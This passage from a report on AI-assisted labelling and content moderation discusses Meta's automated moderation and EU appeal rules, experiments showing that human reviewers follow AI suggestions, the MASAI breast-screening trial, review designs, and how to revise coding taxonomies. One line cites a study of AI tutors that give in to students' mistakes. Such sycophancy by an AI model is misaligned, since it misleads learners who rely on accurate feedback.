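The rule also limits how far platforms can cut their review teams. If users complained about 1% of the 630 million actions in the EU's database, the eight platforms would have had 6.3 million complaints to decide with human involvement in six months. A system that finds more violations will probably lead to more complaints, unless it makes far fewer mistakes. If platforms cut reviewers in proportion to the first decisions that AI takes over, they would therefore have too few people to handle the complaints.

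How much a person has to do is less clear. An employee who reads the post and its context has plainly taken part in the decision, but one who approves 500 of a model's recommendations in an hour may satisfy the Act's wording while adding very little. The Act also lets users take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

Outside the EU, users depend mainly on local law and the platform's promises. Meta says that anyone can appeal and that people make the final decision on disabled accounts, but it doesn't make the same promise about every removed post. A political activist in Kenya could therefore have weaker protection than one in Poland, even though the AI is probably less reliable in Swahili than in Polish.

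### What critics ask for and how Meta responds

Civil-liberties groups have mostly accepted that platforms will use automation and have concentrated on the right to challenge its decisions. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which several of these groups drew up in 2018 and revised in 2021, appeals should go to a person who had no part in the original decision. The Digital Services Act doesn't require a different reviewer.

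Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, including 514 on Meta's platforms. It had counted 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the monthly rate there rose almost fivefold. The rise may partly reflect the group becoming better known, and Infobae points out that the incidents don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. Users reported appealing in 296 cases, but only 98 of those had a documented response, and nobody knows whether a person wrote it. The missing responses are more worrying than the rise in incidents, because Meta offers appeals as the safeguard against its mistakes.

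Meta told the Guardian that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless. This responds to the charge of deliberate bias, but not to the charge that a model misreads certain kinds of speech, which could affect activists more than others even if no one at Meta intended it.

The Oversight Board takes a middle position. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed Meta's March plan for its potential to reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from some of the worst material. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards have to keep up with sudden crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the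 models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also want regular audits of real decisions and independent oversight. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues more generally that platforms should build freedom of expression and human rights into these tools from the start.

Meta has promised to share "both successes and challenges" and to consult the Board, regulators and outside experts as the change proceeds. It says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the Board's recommendations, which is a loose promise. Meta and the Board are closest on disabled accounts. Infobae reports that in June 2026 the Board recommended clearer explanations and more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases. Meta already has people make the final decision on those appeals. The two are further apart on publishing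 test results. The Board asked in March for evidence from different cultures and conflict zones, and in November Meta responded to critics by giving two global averages.

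## Experiments on what expert review adds

Sending a label to an expert improves it only if the expert notices when the model is wrong. Experts also sometimes replace a right label with a wrong one. Suppose the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of items, and reviewers correct a share $c$ of its errors but spoil a share $s$ of its right labels. The error rate after review is

$$(1-c)\mu + s(1-\mu)$$

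which is lower than $\mu$ only when

$$c > s\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}$$

If the model is wrong on 30% of items and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct labels, they need to correct only about 5% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If the model is wrong on 5% of items, they need to correct more than 38% of its errors. Reviewers therefore need to be more alert when checking a feature the model labels reliably, although they see an error only about once in 20 items.

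### The Bureau of Labor Statistics study of suggested codes

In 2015, BLS planned an experiment to test whether machine-suggested codes would make human coders more accurate. It had too few coders for a large study, and it worried that coders who disliked an early version would never be willing to try suggestions again. It therefore planned to recruit 1,260 online workers with good records on categorisation tasks. Each would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose the injured person's job from ten titles. 1,200 of the workers would also see three suggested titles, and the other 60 would see none.

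Some workers would see the suggestions before choosing, and others only after a first choice, which they could then change. Some would read that the program was highly accurate and others that it might make mistakes. The suggestions would come with probabilities, with ranks or with neither. In half the cases, the wrong titles would have the higher probabilities or ranks.

BLS does not appear to have published any results, so the study is useful mainly as a design. The right title was always among the three suggestions, so the experiment could show whether people follow a misleading ranking, but not what they do when every suggestion is wrong, a situation cancer registry staff face in their daily work.

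### How suggestions change human labels

Bierema, Hoskinson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying cognitive bias in educational researchers*, studied specialists who were checking a computer's codes for students' answers. Seeing the computer's codes biased the specialists' own coding, even though they knew about this risk. The size and direction of the bias varied between specialists, so a single standard correction can't remove it.

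*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines in New York, using a codebook with 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

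The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when the form showed no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it did, depending on the display. Telling workers that the labels came from AI so made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

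The drift changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, and workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. It also changed how good GPT-4 looked. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity, first against the unaided labels and then against the assisted ones:

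| Theme | GPT-4's score against unaided labels | GPT-4's score against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Life after the pandemic | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Trust in community organisations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |

For tiered deployment, the change in which features GPT-4 labels best is a bigger problem than the rise in its average score. GPT-4 did better on unmet needs than on trust when scored against unaided labels, but much better on trust than on unmet needs when scored against assisted labels. An organisation that used assisted labels as its reference could therefore automate the wrong features. The scores for single themes are noisy, since most themes appeared in fewer than 25 excerpts, but the average rose by almost the same amount when the researchers used Llama 3.1 both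 to supply the suggestions and as the model they scored.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and a suggestion may have reminded them of a theme they had overlooked. Even if suggestions do no harm to the labels, though, they can still ruin them as a test of the model. Suppose a model labels a yes-or-no feature on 1,000 items and gets 800 right:

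| | Expert works blind | Expert sees the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right where the model is right | 740 of 800 | 780 of 800 |
| Expert right where the model is wrong | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Items on which expert and model agree | 78% | 86% |

In this example, the expert is equally accurate with or without the model's suggestions. But an expert who sees them repeats more of the model's mistakes, so a model that is 80% accurate appears to be 86% accurate when scored against that expert's labels. An organisation could reasonably use these labels in its statistics, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether the model can work alone.

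High agreement between reviewers is also poor evidence of quality if they all saw the same suggestion. Copying that suggestion will raise kappa and alpha and make a vague definition look clear.

An earlier label can also sway a second model used as the reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Duricic, 2026) tested eight language models that judged content with or without information about an earlier verdict. On industry data with human reference labels, seeing an earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label the models had been shown. Telling the models to ignore the earlier verdict improved their accuracy somewhat but did not reduce their overall tendency to follow it.

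### Whether a person and a model together beat the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with AI to each working alone. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

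People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an expert tier where reviewers see the AI's suggestions.

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it in their analysis.

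The comparison is a little biased against the pairs because the baseline is the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be too high. If a person and a model were equally good, the baseline would still tend to be above their true level. This bias is largest in small experiments where the two perform similarly, so it probably explains some of the −0.23 but little of the −0.54.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found losses in experiments with generative AI, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether newer AI might have changed the result. Across the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis*, drawn from 420 papers, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse than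 the better of the person or the AI (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

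This pattern probably applies to injury coding, where Measure's network was more accurate than the manual process on every code. If the bureau's coders behave like the people in these experiments, showing them the network's codes would make their coding more accurate, but still less accurate than the network's.

However, the averages cover all the items in an experiment. A model can be better than experts overall but worse on the uncertain items that a mixed tier sends for review. An organisation should therefore compare the model and the experts on a sample of those items. If the experts aren't better there, the review is wasted, with or without suggestions.

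Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Tiered deployment divides work this way, since either the model or an expert decides each label. The evidence that dividing the work helps is still limited. The 2026 result (p = 0.031) was one of several exploratory comparisons, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

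### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

Radiologists have years of training and strong reasons to be careful, so they are a good group for testing whether experts catch a model's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

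| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers missed more than half of the wrong suggestions and rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. If these rates held across the 40 test cases, the very experienced readers were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%, compared with 70% for accepting every suggestion.

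The figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals, because the 30% error rate is far higher than that of any system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The gap between the columns also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it includes the help from right ones.

In a smaller study, ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the scan was normal. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, which again makes the size of the effect uncertain. For labelling, the result means that leaving a post unflagged can influence a reviewer as much as flagging it.

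Training doesn't reliably prevent people from being misled by bad AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six cases. Those whose model gave dangerous advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave sound advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped.

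In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A senior coder who checks a junior colleague's labels may be misled just as easily, so an organisation that compares AI-assisted review with its old procedures should remember that the old procedures may have had the same weakness.

### The MASAI trial

These experiments used artificial error rates and had no consequences for patients. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a complete human review process in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support.

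In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of these cancers.

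| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the standard group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no difference in false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the standard group.

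The drop from 93 to 82 interval cancers can't establish that AI support reduced their number. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. At the upper end of the interval, AI support would lead to about three additional interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

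The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The trial could count only cancers found at screening or in the interval, so the AI group's sensitivity is 338/(338 + 82). That group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years under standard screening. Some were probably dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, but others may never have caused harm. Finding those would raise measured sensitivity while exposing women to needless treatment.

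The details are mostly encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they could spread, and 75 invasive cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, against 89 in the comparison group. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless tumours treated. Results from the next screening round would help, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

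### Why patient outcomes show more than agreement

Interval cancers are found independently of the radiologists' or the software's original judgement. In the standard group, 93 women learned they had cancer after two radiologists' readings had led to no diagnosis. Some of those tumours would not have been visible on the scan. But if a model had flagged all 93 scans, a benchmark that used the radiologists' decisions as reference labels would have counted 93 false alarms. Measuring agreement with experts can't show that a model is better than they are, or that both miss the same cases.

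The trial's results also reflect how radiologists behaved with the software. If they had stopped looking carefully at scans without marks, as the British readers apparently did, interval cancers should have increased. The trial ruled out a large increase. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them, but any such losses were probably small or offset by other gains.

MASAI doesn't show which part of the arrangement helped. The software both decided how many radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas, and the trial had no group with only one of these changes. The marks may account for most of the increase in detection. The trial is therefore good evidence that a well-designed system can safely halve the number of expert readings, but weak evidence that having fewer cases makes experts more accurate.

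MASAI also provides no evidence for an automated tier in which nobody reviews low-risk cases, since at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial more closely resembles a platform where one moderator reads most reported posts and two read possible threats.

Results from other countries, mostly from non-randomised comparisons, suggest that a programme's design matters as much as the software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found per 1,000 women rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, and that the rate in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Recalls varied more, falling by 20% in Denmark and rising by 13% in a Spanish programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports these recall figures and attributes such differences to the threshold and to how programmes settle disagreements. It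 adds that each programme chooses its own workload saving when it sets the threshold. The 44% saving in MASAI proved safe in one programme, but other programmes can't assume it would be safe for them.

Few labelling programmes can check their labels against a later outcome as good as interval cancers. A cancer registry can check discarded reports against death certificates, but no later event will show whether an advertisement used a "marketing strategy". For such features, blind expert labels are the best available substitute for an outcome.

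### Designs for review

Some ways of organising review have experimental support, while others are mainly sensible recommendations:

| Design | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second labelling | The expert labels an item without seeing the model's label | Tested in breast screening |
| Suggestion after a first judgement | The expert records a label, sees the model's and may change it | BLS planned a test but published no results |
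| Seeded test cases | The organisation plants wrong labels among those awaiting review | Used to measure reviewers, recommended for keeping them alert |
| Workload limits | Each reviewer handles a limited number of items | Recommended because attention declines with fatigue |
| Disclosure, warnings and training | Reviewers learn that the label comes from AI or may be wrong | Tested, but reviewers still followed wrong labels |

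Blind labelling has the best support. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading. However, blind labelling doesn't reduce the number of first readings, and someone has to settle the disagreements. It may be too expensive for routine labelling, but audit samples and sets of reference labels are small enough that there is little excuse for not using it there.

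Showing experts the model's suggestion after they make a first judgement is a promising compromise. The first label is independent of the model, so the organisation can use it to score the model, and the second can still benefit from the model's help. If the system stores both labels, the first can still be used for scoring even when experts later switch to wrong suggestions. The main risk is that experts who know a suggestion is coming will put less effort into their first answer. With its design, BLS could have measured part of this effect by comparing first choices with those of workers who never saw suggestions.

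Seeded cases measure $c$, the share of errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. Without seeding, an organisation with a natural error rate of 5% would need about 2,000 items to get 100 errors, and blind experts would first have to find them. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because obvious ones make the estimate of $c$ too high. Real errors found in blind audits are therefore the best source. The organisation has to remove the planted labels before it publishes any data.

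Dratsch and colleagues used this method to measure how radiologists respond to bad advice. Their experiment doesn't show that planting errors in everyday work makes reviewers more careful. MASAI likewise reduced the total number of readings but didn't test a limit on each radiologist's workload. An organisation could test both measures by randomly varying the number of planted errors and the length of reviewers' queues, then comparing how many errors reviewers catch. Platforms that are cutting their moderation teams have particular reason to run this test before the queues grow.

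AI suggestions may also weaken the skills that blind review depends on. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI for detecting adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so changes in the patients could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez proposes regularly testing clinicians without AI and monitoring how often they override it, but notes that both ideas still need validation. A labelling programme could build such tests into its audits by having every expert label some items blind each month. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the model is accurate or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

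## Audits of disagreement: when to revise the taxonomy

When an expert and a model label an item differently, the model may be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both labels. Organisations usually count all three as the model's mistake, but the right fix depends on the cause. Rewriting a definition helps only if it is vague, in which case a better model won't solve the problem.

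### Three causes and their remedies

Measure divides the errors of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' early injury coding models in much this way. Some came from ambiguity in the task, some from errors and gaps in the human codes used for training, and the rest from the models themselves. The "firefighter/paramedic" mentioned earlier is an example of ambiguity, because the job fits two occupation codes and coders differ on which to choose.

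No rule covers this job title specifically. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* place any worker who fits two occupations in the one that requires more skill or, if there is no measurable difference in skill, in the one that takes up more of their time. A coder who sees only the job title can't tell how the worker's time is divided, and may not know which occupation requires more skill. The Bureau could fix this by asking employers about the worker's main duties or by writing a rule for the title. Measure warns that removing such ambiguities takes substantial changes to the data collection or the classification.

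Such ambiguities are probably common, since pairs of the regional experts who coded the test reports agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. With hundreds of possible codes, two experts rarely make the same mistake by chance, so they agree mainly when both are right. Each expert would then be right about 84% of the time (0.84² ≈ 0.70), and less often if they share some mistakes. Measure's network averaged 82% over the six codes, so much of its remaining error may be ambiguity that a better model couldn't remove. To decide which codes to revise, the Bureau would need the agreement rate for each feature, and then for each pair of codes that the experts confuse.

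The causes look different when several experts label the disputed items again without seeing the earlier labels:

| Cause | What the experts tend to do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Split, often between the same two labels | Rewrite the definition or collect more information |
| Wrong human label | Agree with one another and with the model | Correct the label and search for similar mistakes |
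| Model error | Agree with one another and with the original label | Improve the prompt, the training or the model, or leave the feature to experts |

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses similar categories but adds a case missing from the table, in which the codebook doesn't cover a question because its writers never decided it. Someone then has to decide what the organisation wants to measure, and the person who edits the wording may not have the authority to do that.

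### Relabelling without seeing the earlier labels

One split among experts is weak evidence that the taxonomy needs revising. If three experts each get a clear yes-or-no feature right 90% of the time and err independently, they will still split on 27% of items. An auditor should look for the same split on many similar items.

Experts can also agree because they share a convention that nobody wrote down. Tai and Li cite a codebook that sorts statements about European Union summits by whether a politician claims credit, shares it or shifts blame. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model given the same document also lacks the unwritten conventions, so some of its "errors" will be failures to follow them. At least one of the people who relabel should therefore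 come from outside the original team.

The Kentucky cancer registry's review of 600 reports was a careful audit of this kind. Hands and colleagues drew equal numbers of reports labelled reportable and non-reportable. Two specialists judged each report independently, from its text alone, and a third settled their disagreements. The share labelled reportable fell from 50.0% to 39.8%. Because the sample was evenly split by design, this result measures errors in the original labels, not how common cancer reports are.

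The model had disagreed with the original label on only two of the 63 reports whose labels changed, so an audit limited to such disagreements would have missed the other 61.

All but one of the 63 moved out of the reportable group, and not all of these were simple mistakes. Six had the category "History of Cancer", which the researchers had counted as reportable when they reduced the registry's categories to two. The reviewers judged all six not reportable, so the fault probably lies in how the categories were reduced, and one new rule could fix it. The other 56 had the category "Needs Review". The original specialists had kept anything that might be a cancer, while the reviewers looked for a finding that the guidelines require the registry to record. The two groups in effect used different definitions of "reportable", and the registry may need both, one for deciding what to keep and one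 for scoring the model.

### Why checking only the disputed items is misleading

Audits often send only disputed items back to people, because this takes less of their time. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) describes such an audit at Amazon, where the researchers were building an ontology, a map of how concepts relate to one another. Annotators decided whether one concept was required for another, such as verbal communication for mentoring. A Claude model then labelled 324 pairs, and its labels differed from the settled human labels on 16. The researchers returned these 16 to the original annotators with the model's reasoning, and the annotators accepted the model's label for all of them.

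This is weak evidence that the model was right in all 16 cases. The annotators knew which answer came from the model and had read its argument, and the experiments on suggested labels show how strongly this can sway people. They took about a minute per pair, down from four in their earlier discussions. Itoku and colleagues count the shorter time as a benefit, but it could also mean that the annotators examined the cases less closely.

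Reviewing only disagreements can raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. Here, the review raises it from 95% to 100%, but nobody rechecked the other 308 pairs, on which the model and the humans agreed. If both were wrong on 5% of those pairs, the model's true accuracy would still be about 95%.

In another audit, the annotators were at fault less often. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) attributes 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31 to the annotators. It also warns that the annotators may have been wrong where the models agreed with them. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a check of cases where labels agreed. Two model judges had assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistakes. People reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed and overturned ten.

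Relabelling only the disputed items can leave a dataset with two standards. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), new adjudicators reviewed summaries on which two models agreed with each other but not with the human label. They labelled 83% of the disputed summaries from one dataset and 73% from the other as containing an invented claim, because they tended to choose that label at any hint of inconsistency. The models' accuracy rose under the new labels. But if the adjudicators were stricter than the original annotators, the undisputed items still carry labels from the more lenient standard.

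A better design mixes disputed items with a random sample of undisputed ones and hides which are which. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close to this. Its adjudicators didn't see the labels, and it included a control sample of items on which both models had matched the labels.

### The model's reasons and the boundary between labels

A model's stated reasons can help an auditor find an unclear clause in the codebook. If the stated reason for choosing "fall" is repeatedly that the worker slipped first, the auditor should check whether the codebook has a rule for a slip followed by a strain. But a model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong label, and that reason may not be what determined the label. Tai and Li treat such explanations only as supplementary information. It makes sense to read them after the blind relabelling, as a source of hypotheses.

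The pattern of errors is more useful. An auditor can count how often the model confuses one label with another. Errors spread across many labels suggest a weak model or careless labelling, while a cluster between two labels suggests that the line between them is unclear. In the Amazon study, the model used five levels from "always necessary" to "not necessary", and only "always" counted as required. All 16 disputes involved pairs it had rated "always" or "usually", and none involved the 190 pairs it had placed in the lowest three levels.

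A cluster of disagreements alone doesn't prove that the definition is at fault, because a model can misapply a clear rule in the same way every time. The auditor has to check whether people also disagree with each other on those cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compares how people and a model judged whether a chatbot held its position or gave way when challenged. Most disagreements were about partly giving way. On 30 items that two people had labelled, kappa was 0.395 between the people and 0.405 to 0.469 between each person and the model. This suggests that the definition is at fault, although 30 items are too few to establish it firmly.

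In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three authors, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models labelled texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the people. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement with most of the recent models rose too.

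They conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to good models on quality alone. That goes too far, because people and models can share a misreading of the codebook. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped write most of the codebooks, which may have made the instructions unusually easy for models to follow. The main findings did hold for three studies with their original codebooks.

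Tai and Li use a procedure to find unclear boundaries between labels. They identify the labels with the worst or most lopsided errors, read five to ten affected texts for each error pattern, and revise the codebook only if the same faulty clause explains most of them. They then test the new wording on new texts. Their model did worst on the catch-all label "other" when it used a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. It also found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, although it was right 85% of the time when it used that label. Revisions reduced the targeted errors in both codebooks they audited.

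Five texts are very few for such a decision. A clause that explains only 30% of the errors would still appear in at least three of five texts about 16% of the time. Some of the revisions helped one language model but not another. An organisation should have people test the new wording too, because a change that helps only one model may just be a better prompt for that model.

### How much a definition decides

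*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Under its narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. Under its broad definition, which required only that mental health be at least a minor topic, 30,394 (4.90%) qualified, about 23 times as many.

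Both definitions are valid, because a company planning crisis support needs something close to the narrow one, while a researcher studying how people talk to chatbots about their feelings needs the broad one. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three groups separately: crises, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations.

The published interval for the broad estimate, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error. In a test on 370 conversations, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so false alarms alone could produce an estimate of around 5%. The published accuracy rates imply that the classifier flagged about 51 of the 370 test conversations, or 14%, nearly three times the broad share in the full dataset. The test may therefore have used a different cut-off or an unusual sample, and its error rates may not apply to either estimate.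 The two human reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.65, so the reference labels depended partly on who was labelling.

### What is lost when a hard feature is dropped

An organisation can drop a feature that labellers disagree on instead of revising it. In *Mpox on Instagram* (Havron, Chenault and colleagues, 2026), two people tested a codebook of 72 variables on 63 posts about the 2022 mpox outbreak. After two rounds, kappa ranged from −0.17 to 1.0, with a median of 0.83. The researchers dropped variables with low agreement, including how posts portrayed risk factors, how serious they made the disease seem and whether they urged readers to act.

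This kept unreliable numbers out of the results, but the researchers could not directly answer one of the study's questions, which was what posts conveyed about the causes of mpox. They used advice on prevention as a substitute. A post that says "get vaccinated" doesn't show whether its author blamed gay men for the outbreak or explained that anyone can catch the virus through close contact. The study reports that 82.7% of posts contained an illustration or text on an image, which is easy to label but much less useful to a health agency than what posts said about causes.

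The test was also too small to justify dropping a rare variable. If two coders each mark a different post out of 63, they agree on 97% of posts, but kappa is slightly below zero. Before dropping an important variable, researchers should test it on a sample chosen to contain more cases. If agreement stays low, they can keep the variable in the expert tier, have two people label every item and publish the two counts as a range. Dropping the variable makes sense if the results wouldn't change what anyone does.

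### Ways to revise a taxonomy

The SOC Policy Committee, which maintains the US occupation codes, has published its replies to hundreds of requests for changes. *Public comments received in response to the May 22, 2014 Federal Register* (2016) covers surgical assistants, baristas and many other occupations, and includes examples of most kinds of revision.

**Splitting a label** helps when users need to count some of its cases separately and the records let coders tell those cases apart. The committee proposed separate codes for surgical assistants, previously counted with surgical technologists, and for paramedics, previously counted with emergency medical technicians. It rejected many other splits because agencies couldn't collect the data reliably.

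**Merging labels** helps when coders can't tell them apart and users don't need the distinction. When the committee was asked to clarify the line between industrial machinery mechanics and millwrights, it recommended combining them. Merging nearly always raises raw agreement, so higher agreement alone doesn't justify it. If an agency merged "threat" with "insult", its labels would be more consistent, but it could no longer use them to find threats.

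Adding a tie-breaking rule leaves the labels unchanged and specifies which one coders should use when more than one fits. This takes little effort, and it works if the item contains the information needed to apply the rule. Exclusion notes do a similar job for two neighbouring labels. The committee added one to separate property title examiners from loan officers.

An "other" or "unclear" label lets coders avoid forcing items into labels that don't fit. The two labels should be separate. "Other" means the coder knows what the item is but no listed label fits, and a growing number of such items may call for a new label. "Unclear" means the item doesn't contain enough information, so a new label wouldn't help. Both need explicit conditions for use, or coders will use them to avoid difficult decisions.

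Recording several labels suits items that belong in more than one group. In the mpox study, 57.4% of the organisations' posts came from businesses and 52.8% from news outlets, because one account could be both. The shares then add up to more than 100%, and coders have more ways to disagree.

A tie-breaker would make coders consistent about firefighter/paramedics, but one of each worker's two jobs would still go uncounted. Several groups asked the committee for combined codes, but it separated paramedics from other emergency medical technicians instead, which doesn't help with someone who is also a firefighter. The *EMS Counts Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill introduced in June 2025, would require separate codes for firefighter/EMTs and firefighter/paramedics, on the grounds that the official count of emergency medical workers leaves them out. The Bureau should use the same rule for injuries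 and for employment, because otherwise it would divide the injuries of one group of workers by the size of another.

*LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by Google staff, suggests using a table that compares the model's labels with known ones to choose revisions. It suggests sharpening a label that partly overlaps with another, splitting or rewriting one that is spread over several, and removing one that the model hardly ever uses, unless experts consider it essential. That exception is important because a label for a new hazard is also rarely used at first.

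### One revision from old wording to new

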